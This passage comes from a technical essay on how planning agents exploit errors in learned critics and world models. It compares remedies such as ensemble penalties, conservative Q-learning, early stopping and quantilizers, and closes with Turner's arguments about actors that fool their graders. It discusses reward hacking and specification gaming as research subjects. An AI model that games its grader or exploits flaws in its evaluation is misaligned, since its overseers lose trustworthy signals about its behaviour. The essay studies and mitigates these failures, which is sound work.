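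Any critic trained on the robot's recordings would probably overrate tall stacks, because people usually carried them off in those recordings. A preference that survives a new seed can therefore come from either the written cost or a flaw in the data. On the Wall task, for example, the mislabelled positions would very likely cause the same errors in a retrained world model. To separate the two causes, engineers need to change the data as well as the seed.

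No one seems to have retrained a planner's critic and checked which plans win afterward. Bai and Xiong trained three versions of their model independently, and the learned cost's rank correlation with the number of steps was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.02. But three costs can have the same overall correlation and still overrate different states. Mylonas and Spyropoulos come closer to this test by comparing two encoders at individual positions, although the encoders differ in much more than their seeds. Both encoders tended to ignore the wall, but the resulting errors were largest in different places. A designer who kept only what the encoders had in common would still have kept the tendency to ignore the wall.

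### What coherence theorems add

Another approach is to infer an agent's objective from its choices alone. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome a known probability. They proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if those preferences meet four conditions.

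- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

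People in AI safety often call results like this coherence theorems and take them to prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the cited theorems proves this. There are arguments for the claim, but they need further assumptions. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar, which violates completeness. They can still avoid dominated strategies by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

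A planner that gives every plan a single number has no gaps of this kind, because it can compare any two plans and one extra point breaks a tie. Its code is enough to show, without a theorem, that it tries to maximize something at each decision, but that need not be *expected* utility. For example, a planner that judges each plan by its worst predicted outcome, as LeCun's could, prefers a certain cost of 1 to a certain cost of 2, but is indifferent once both plans carry the same 10% risk of a cost of 100. This violates the independence axiom, although the planner still minimizes an explicit score.

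The theorems are less help in determining *what* the planner maximizes. Shah objects that any behaviour, even aimless twitching, maximizes some utility function, because one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes this objection and replies that coherence arguments still imply a pressure on agents to pursue goals. That may be so, but a planner already has a score to pursue, and the open question is how that score relates to the written cost.

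Two explanations fit the robot's choice to stack the plates. Its objective may favor a clear table and it wrongly expects someone to carry the stack away, or its objective may favor stacks and it expects the stack to stay. Leonard Savage proved that an agent's probabilities and utilities can both be derived from its preferences, so one could test a person by offering bets on whether anyone will collect the plates. This test doesn't work on the critic, because it outputs a single number for the state, which already combines any expectation about people with any value placed on stacks.

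### Maximizing now and maximizing over time

Even if every decision maximizes a score, the decisions together may not serve any single objective. LeCun's summed score gives an example, again with a perfect critic that looks one step ahead and a planner that simulates two steps. The robot has a pile of dishes to put away, and the dishwasher will be free from step 2. The robot can put the dishes away at step 2 at a cost of 4, or it can move the pile aside at step 1 at a cost of 1 and put the dishes away at step 3 at a cost of 5.

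The costs of these plans are (0, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 5), and the formula c₁ + 2c₂ + c₃ gives them scores of 8 and 6. The robot chooses the second plan because its score is lower, moves the pile aside, and then plans again. Putting the dishes away immediately now has costs of (4, 0, 0) and a score of 4, while waiting has costs of (0, 5, 0) and a score of 10, so the robot puts them away immediately. Its total cost is 5, whereas the first plan would have had a total cost of 4, and moving the pile achieved nothing. The robot followed a dominated strategy by choosing the best-scoring plan both times.

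Training the critic also changes the score. Before the correction, the robot prefers building a stack to carrying the dishes off, and afterwards it prefers carrying them off, so no fixed ranking of the two plans fits both preferences. One can still say that the robot aimed throughout to minimize the written cost and that its forecasts improved. That description suits a critic that learns directly from the recorded intrinsic cost. It suits TD-MPC2 less well, because its critics learn largely from one another's earlier estimates. If the critic also absorbs culture and norms, as Dawid and LeCun propose, some of its changes look more like new values than better forecasts.

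### When is an error an objective?

There is a good case for describing most of a critic's errors as mistakes rather than objectives, just as people don't say that a hiker who ends up at a lake because of a faulty map was trying to reach the lake. A small error that never changes which plan is chosen has no effect on what the agent does. An unstable error, like critic A's overrating of trays, disappears with the next training run and doesn't help an engineer predict how another copy of the robot will behave. If experience soon corrects an error, calling it an objective wrongly suggests that the agent would hold on to it.

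The size of the critic's error is a poor guide to which objective the planner is pursuing. A huge error doesn't affect which plan is chosen if it is the same for every plan, while a much smaller one can redirect the agent if it always favours the same kind of state.

The comparison with the hiker fails if the critic is frozen. The hiker sees the lake and stops trusting the map, but the planner will return to the overrated state the next day. If someone moves the plates to the other end of the table, the robot searches for another way to build a stack, because the critic rates the finished stack rather than particular arm movements. People usually say an agent has a goal when it keeps reaching the same result by different routes. For predicting what this robot will do next, building stacks is a goal, even though it began as a mistake about how to clear the table.

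## What narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

The engineers want the robot to stop building stacks of plates. They can, without rewriting the cost, change how the planner scores plans, how hard it searches, what its networks learn from, or how far ahead it simulates. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian and colleagues tried several such changes on the same 148 Wall problems, with one search per problem.

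| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range seen in training | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five world models | 61% |
| Penalize plans that fail the round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the mislabelled training data | 82% |

The errors on Wall are in the world model, so the order could differ for a faulty critic. Correcting the data helped most, but the engineers first had to discover that the data were wrong.

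### Penalizing disagreement

A planner with several critics can lower a plan's score by κ times the standard deviation of their estimates, as in PL-MPC, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that chooses lists of items to show users. The system applies the same rule to learned reward models and also trains each model on different batches of data. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data, lowers each imagined reward in proportion to the uncertainty of an ensemble of world models.

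The penalty can only detect errors that the critics don't share. Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a part common to all of them, with variance s², and an independent part of its own, with variance u². The average of m critics then has an error variance of

s² + u²/m

If s² = u² = 1, averaging five critics instead of using one lowers the variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more critics can't lower it below 1. Disagreement among the critics depends only on u², so it can't be used to measure the error they share.

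Five critics trained on the same recordings would probably share the robot's error about stacks. They might estimate the remaining cost of a stack at 9, 10, 10, 11 and 10, when it is really 66. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.63, so if κ is 1, the penalty adds less than a point to the stack's score of 46. κ would have to be about 38 to raise that score above the 70 for carrying items off, even if the critics agreed perfectly about carrying. With κ that large, small disagreements would decide most of the robot's other choices.

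Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models for language reduced the exploitation of errors. The ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained from different seeds than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some kinds of exploitation survived because all the members made similar mistakes.

Measuring the correlation between pairs of critics isn't enough to tell how safe an ensemble is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a result that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every member fails at once. For example, suppose that each of three critics fails half the time and that every pairwise correlation is zero. If the third critic fails when exactly one of the other two does, all three never fail together. If it fails when both or neither of the others do, all three fail together a quarter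 of the time.

Disagreement can also be a poor guide when the errors are not shared. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran LeWorldModel four times per plan with random parts of the network switched off, and penalized plans whose predicted endings varied between runs. Each test used 100 seeds of 50 episodes. The strongest penalty raised success by 3.3 points on Reacher but lowered it by 4.5 on Push-T and 13.4 on TwoRoom. A weaker penalty raised success on Push-T by 1.4 points, but every penalty they tried lowered it on TwoRoom.

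A more accurate ensemble may not lead to better plans either. In tests reported in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble predicted ten steps ahead with an error of about 0.9, compared with nearly 1.5 for a simpler learned model. Yet the agent collided in 36% to 40% of episodes when planning with the ensemble, and in 12% to 16% when planning with the simpler model.

With a critic, the designers also have to choose the scale of the penalty because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, values can be large without differing much between plans. If every candidate scores between 1,000 and 1,005, a penalty scaled to the size of the scores could easily outweigh the 5 points that separate good plans from bad. Scaling the penalty to the spread of the scores avoids this.

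### Training the critic to be pessimistic

Designers can instead build the caution into the critic. In conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, the critic's training loss includes the extra term

α × [log Σ e^(Q(s,a)) − Q(s,a_data)]

The sum runs over the actions available in state s, and a_data is the recorded action. The logarithm is close to the highest value the critic gives any action. Training therefore lowers the values of highly rated actions and raises the value of the recorded one.

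Suppose a state has two actions, and the critic gives the recorded action a value of 5 and the untried one a value of 9. The bracket is then 4.0. If the critic lowered the untried action's value to 5, the bracket would fall to 0.7. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the critic doesn't overestimate a policy's value on average.

This method needs only one critic, and planning takes no longer. But it lowers the value of an untried action whether or not the 9 was correct, so an agent that learns only from recordings may never find out that the untried action was better. The method also wouldn't help much with the plates, because it is pessimistic only about unfamiliar inputs, and tall stacks are common in the robot's recordings.

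### Stopping early

Stopping the search early requires the least computation of the remedies, since it shortens the search, but it needs a rule for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops CEM when the average cost of the elites has improved by less than 1% in two consecutive rounds.

The rule works when success levels off. On TwoRoom, it used 22 rounds instead of 30, and success was 88% instead of 90%. It also worked with TD-MPC2, which has a learned critic. Across 19 tasks, that planner stopped after 3.8 rounds on average and kept 98.9% of the return it earned with the best fixed number of rounds, up to 12.

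On Wall, the rule hardly helped. The predicted cost kept falling, so planning ran for 29 rounds on average before the rule stopped it. Success was then 36.4%, far below the peak of 57.6% after 11 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no stopping rule based only on the predicted cost can guarantee a good stopping point. For example, the predicted cost could fall identically on two problems, while the plan works only from round 5 to round 14 on the first and only from round 15 onward on the second. The rule would stop at the same round on both, so it would fail on at least one. The proof constructs such a pair but doesn't show how often similar pairs occur in practice.

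A stopping rule has more information if it watches for a rise in disagreement. On Cube, a rule that stopped the search when disagreement among the elites rose 15% above its lowest level gave 68.7% success, compared with 67.0% without it and 71.3% at the best fixed search length. A looser rule, with a 30% threshold, cut success on Push-T from above 90% to 69%.

Engineers can also find the peak by carrying out the plans from every round on test problems. Tian and colleagues got the 56% on Wall by choosing the stopping round this way on separate problems, which required a simulator. On TwoRoom, the round they chose gave the same 77% success as the full search.

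### Staying near familiar plans

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimizing only the distance to a goal does not favor familiar actions or familiar predicted states. To address this, its planner also compares a decoded description of the predicted final state with the goal, then moves the chosen actions into an allowed range.

A simple range limit helped on Wall but lowered success from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. TD-M(PC)² applies a softer version of this limit to its policy network.

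Sometimes the goal lies outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed every training episode that entered one corner of TwoRoom and then gave the agent goals in that corner. Penalizing disagreement raised success by 20 points with one trained model but lowered it by 4 with another, trained on a second sample of the data. An agent that avoids states unlike its model's training data can't be relied on to reach a goal outside that data.

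A large enough error in the score can also outweigh a soft penalty, as it did with the generator that almost never proposed strange plans. The next remedy puts a hard limit on how often the agent can choose such a plan.

### Drawing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It starts from a base distribution D over plans that the designers trust, such as the ways people have been seen to clear a table. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one plan at random from what is left. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the definition formally. A plan a in the top fraction has probability D(a)/q, a plan below it has probability 0, and a plan on the boundary gets whatever probability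 remains. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every plan, however high its score. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If people clearing a table drop a knife near a child in one dinner in 100,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one in 1,000. If their plans do 0.02 points of harm on average, its plans average at most 2. The designers don't need to know which plans the critic overrates. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

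The earlier example, in which one plan in 10,000 triggers a fault in the critic and is really worth −10, shows how much depends on q.

| Top fraction (q) | Chance of the faulty plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −10 |

Picking the best of 10,000 plans was worth −5.3. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets 1.8 from the same plans, and drawing more candidates doesn't lower its result. But the designers need some idea of how rare the faults are to choose a good q, and they have to give up the very best plans.

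CEM also keeps a top fraction, 30 plans out of 300, but repeats this every round. Keeping the top tenth once can make a plan at most ten times as likely as before, and doing so eleven times in a row can make it at most a hundred billion times as likely. Even that limit doesn't hold for CEM, because it refits its bell curves after each cut and so adds plans that were not in the top tenth.

The same multiplication affects an agent that quantilizes each action separately. With q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by ranking whole episodes.

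The limit also holds only if harm is never negative. Suppose half of the base plans turn out 100 points worse than their score and the other half 100 points better. The average harm is 0, so the limit is 0 too, but a quantilizer might draw only from the worse half. Carey proves that when the score can underrate plans without limit, quantilizing has no guarantee, while imitating the base distribution still has one.

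Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, people steered the one-legged Hopper, and the reward was its average forward lean instead of how far and how long it travelled. An agent trained to maximize this reward leaned forward and fell over. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey trained a network to imitate only the recordings with the highest rewards. For q = 0.01, the network imitated about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings.

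The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks, but so did plain imitation of all the recordings. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, even on a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. These agents had neither a planner nor a critic, so the experiment tests the principle against a faulty written reward.

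### Training on the plans that the search finds

The remedies so far do not reduce the errors themselves. Agrawal and colleagues tried to reduce them by fine-tuning DINO-WM, the world model from the Wall experiments, in two ways. One, *Online World Modeling*, uses the planner's own plans.

1. Take the start and end of a recorded episode.
2. Let the gradient planner look for actions that lead from one to the other.
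3. Run those actions in the simulator and record the states that really follow.
4. Add this corrected episode to the data, train the world model on it and repeat.

*Adversarial World Modeling* needs no simulator. For each recorded state z and action a, it looks for small changes δ that make the model's prediction of the next state z′ as wrong as possible. It then trains the model f to predict z′ anyway:

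minimize, over the model's weights, the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

The changes must stay within a fixed size. Solving the inner maximization exactly would be slow, so the method takes a single step in the direction that increases the error fastest. This needs twice as many backward passes as ordinary training. Versions with two or three steps took longer and were not consistently better.

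The revised version of the December 2025 paper gives these success rates for planners that could replan.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After training on perturbed inputs | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

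Training on the planner's own plans seems the more direct fix, but it didn't improve performance on Push-T or Wall. On Push-T, it did remove the gap in accuracy between recorded and planned actions, so that gap can't explain all of the original planner's failures there. Training on perturbed inputs also made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so some of its benefit may come from making good plans easier to find.

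The results for a single CEM search support this. On Push-T, training on perturbed inputs raised CEM's success from 78% to 94%. On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues measured 32% success with the original model. Success was 30% after training on perturbed inputs and 54% after training on simulated plans. The perturbed examples keep the recorded outcomes as their targets, so they can't correct the mislabelled positions, while the simulator supplies new outcomes.

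Large perturbations can hurt performance because the method trains the model to predict the same result for a slightly different action, which is approximately right only when the change is tiny. Performance on Wall could fall sharply when Agrawal and colleagues perturbed the visual state too much.

Both methods correct the world model and leave the score unchanged. In these tests, the score was the distance to the goal, not a critic. Correcting a critic in the same way would take more simulation. One simulator step gives the correct target for predicting the next state, but the correct value of a state depends on everything that follows, so the agent may have to play out the rest of the episode, perhaps several times.

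An agent can also repair its world model during use. Zhang and colleagues updated the model trained without the corner data on the agent's attempts to reach goals there. The success rate rose from 37% to 56%, recovering 38% of the loss caused by the missing data. Updates with shuffled targets still raised it to 46%, so only about half of the gain clearly came from learning the right outcomes.

### Simulating further

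If the planner simulates more steps, the written cost accounts for more of the score and the critic for less. In the earlier example with a constant reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's share falls from 97% at three simulated steps to 90% at ten. Reducing it to half takes 69 steps, which requires 23 times as many passes through the world model per candidate as three steps do.

In Lin and colleagues' bound, the weight of the critic's error falls faster than this, but the world model's errors matter more. If each step adds an error of 1 and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the predicted state is off by 3.3 after three steps, 16 after ten and about 7,200 after 69. Real errors can't grow like this forever, but applying the written cost to a prediction that far off is useless.

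*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. Under a relaxed definition, it derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid exploitation. Designers who lengthen the simulation to escape the critic's errors may exceed that horizon.

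A longer simulation would work for the plates. If the robot simulated 12 steps instead of three, the simulation would show the stack staying on the table, unless the robot's world model had also learned from the recordings that stacks disappear.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence for it | Price | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize disagreement | Wall: 39% to 61% | Several networks, a weight to tune for each task | All the networks share the error |
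| Pessimistic critic | Proof that it avoids overestimates on average | Good but untried actions lose value | The error concerns familiar states |
| Stop early | Wall: 39% to 56%; TD-MPC2 keeps 98.9% of its return | Test runs to find the peak | The best stopping point varies and the cost doesn't reveal it |
| Limit actions to the familiar range | Wall: 39% to 52% | Lower success on Cube and TwoRoom | Familiar actions combine into a misjudged plan |
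| Quantilize | Harm at most 1/q times the base level; better than imitation on one task of three | The very best plans | The base distribution is unsafe, or the agent makes many separate draws |
| Fine-tune on perturbed inputs | Gradient planning on Wall: 80% to 96% | Twice the backward passes | The recorded outcomes are wrong |
| Simulate further | The critic's error counts for less in the worst case | More computation, more prediction error | The world model is worse than the critic |

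### Turner's answers

Turner discussed several repairs of this kind in his 2022 essay with Baker, and rejected most of them as ways to save grader optimization. One repair is to make the grader smarter whenever the actor gets smarter, so that the actor never gets far enough ahead to fool it. Turner doubts that a human-level grader could avoid being fooled by a human-level actor, and he doesn't see why the grader would do better as both became more intelligent.

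Current planners provide only weak evidence on this. TD-MPC2's overestimates persisted even though its critic and policy network train together, while RP1 improved a little after a round of retraining. Turner's actor is dangerous because it reasons about how its grader works, and neither system's planner does that.

Another repair gives the lowest possible grade to any plan that looks suspicious. Turner says this amounts to specifying the grader well enough for every possible plan, which was the original problem. The round-trip check is one such test for suspicious plans, and it worked without being right about every plan, so an imperfect test can be very useful. However, the planner also searches for plans that pass the check. When Tian and colleagues extended the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, as Turner's argument predicts. On Cube it rose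 slightly, from 79% to 82%.

Designers might also penalize the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses. Turner objects that designers would first need a way to read the actor's thoughts, and that a plan could also fool whatever checks those thoughts. The planning experiments can't test this penalty, because CEM has no thoughts about its grader.

The agent could also *satisfice*, or accept any plan that scores above some threshold. Turner replies that a random plan with a very high diamond score might still involve building a dangerous superintelligence. The faulty critic example supports him on high thresholds, since faulty plans make up 0.6% of the plans that score above 3 but two thirds of those that score above 5.5. MIRI adds that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if handing decisions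 to a maximizer is very rare in its base distribution.

Turner responds to quantilizing by asking what the base distribution would be, where to set the cutoff, and whether any cutoff would mostly select plans that really make diamonds if the base distribution weighted all plans equally. There might be no such cutoff. If one plan in 10¹⁵ makes many diamonds and one in 10¹² fools the grader into giving an even higher score, every top fraction contains far more plans that fool the grader than plans that make diamonds.

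Carey's experiments use recorded human behaviour as the base distribution, which answers the first question for tasks that people can already do. They are much less useful for choosing the cutoff, since only the strictest cutoff on Hopper clearly improved on copying people. No recordings exist for a task that nobody has done, such as making diamonds by an unknown process.
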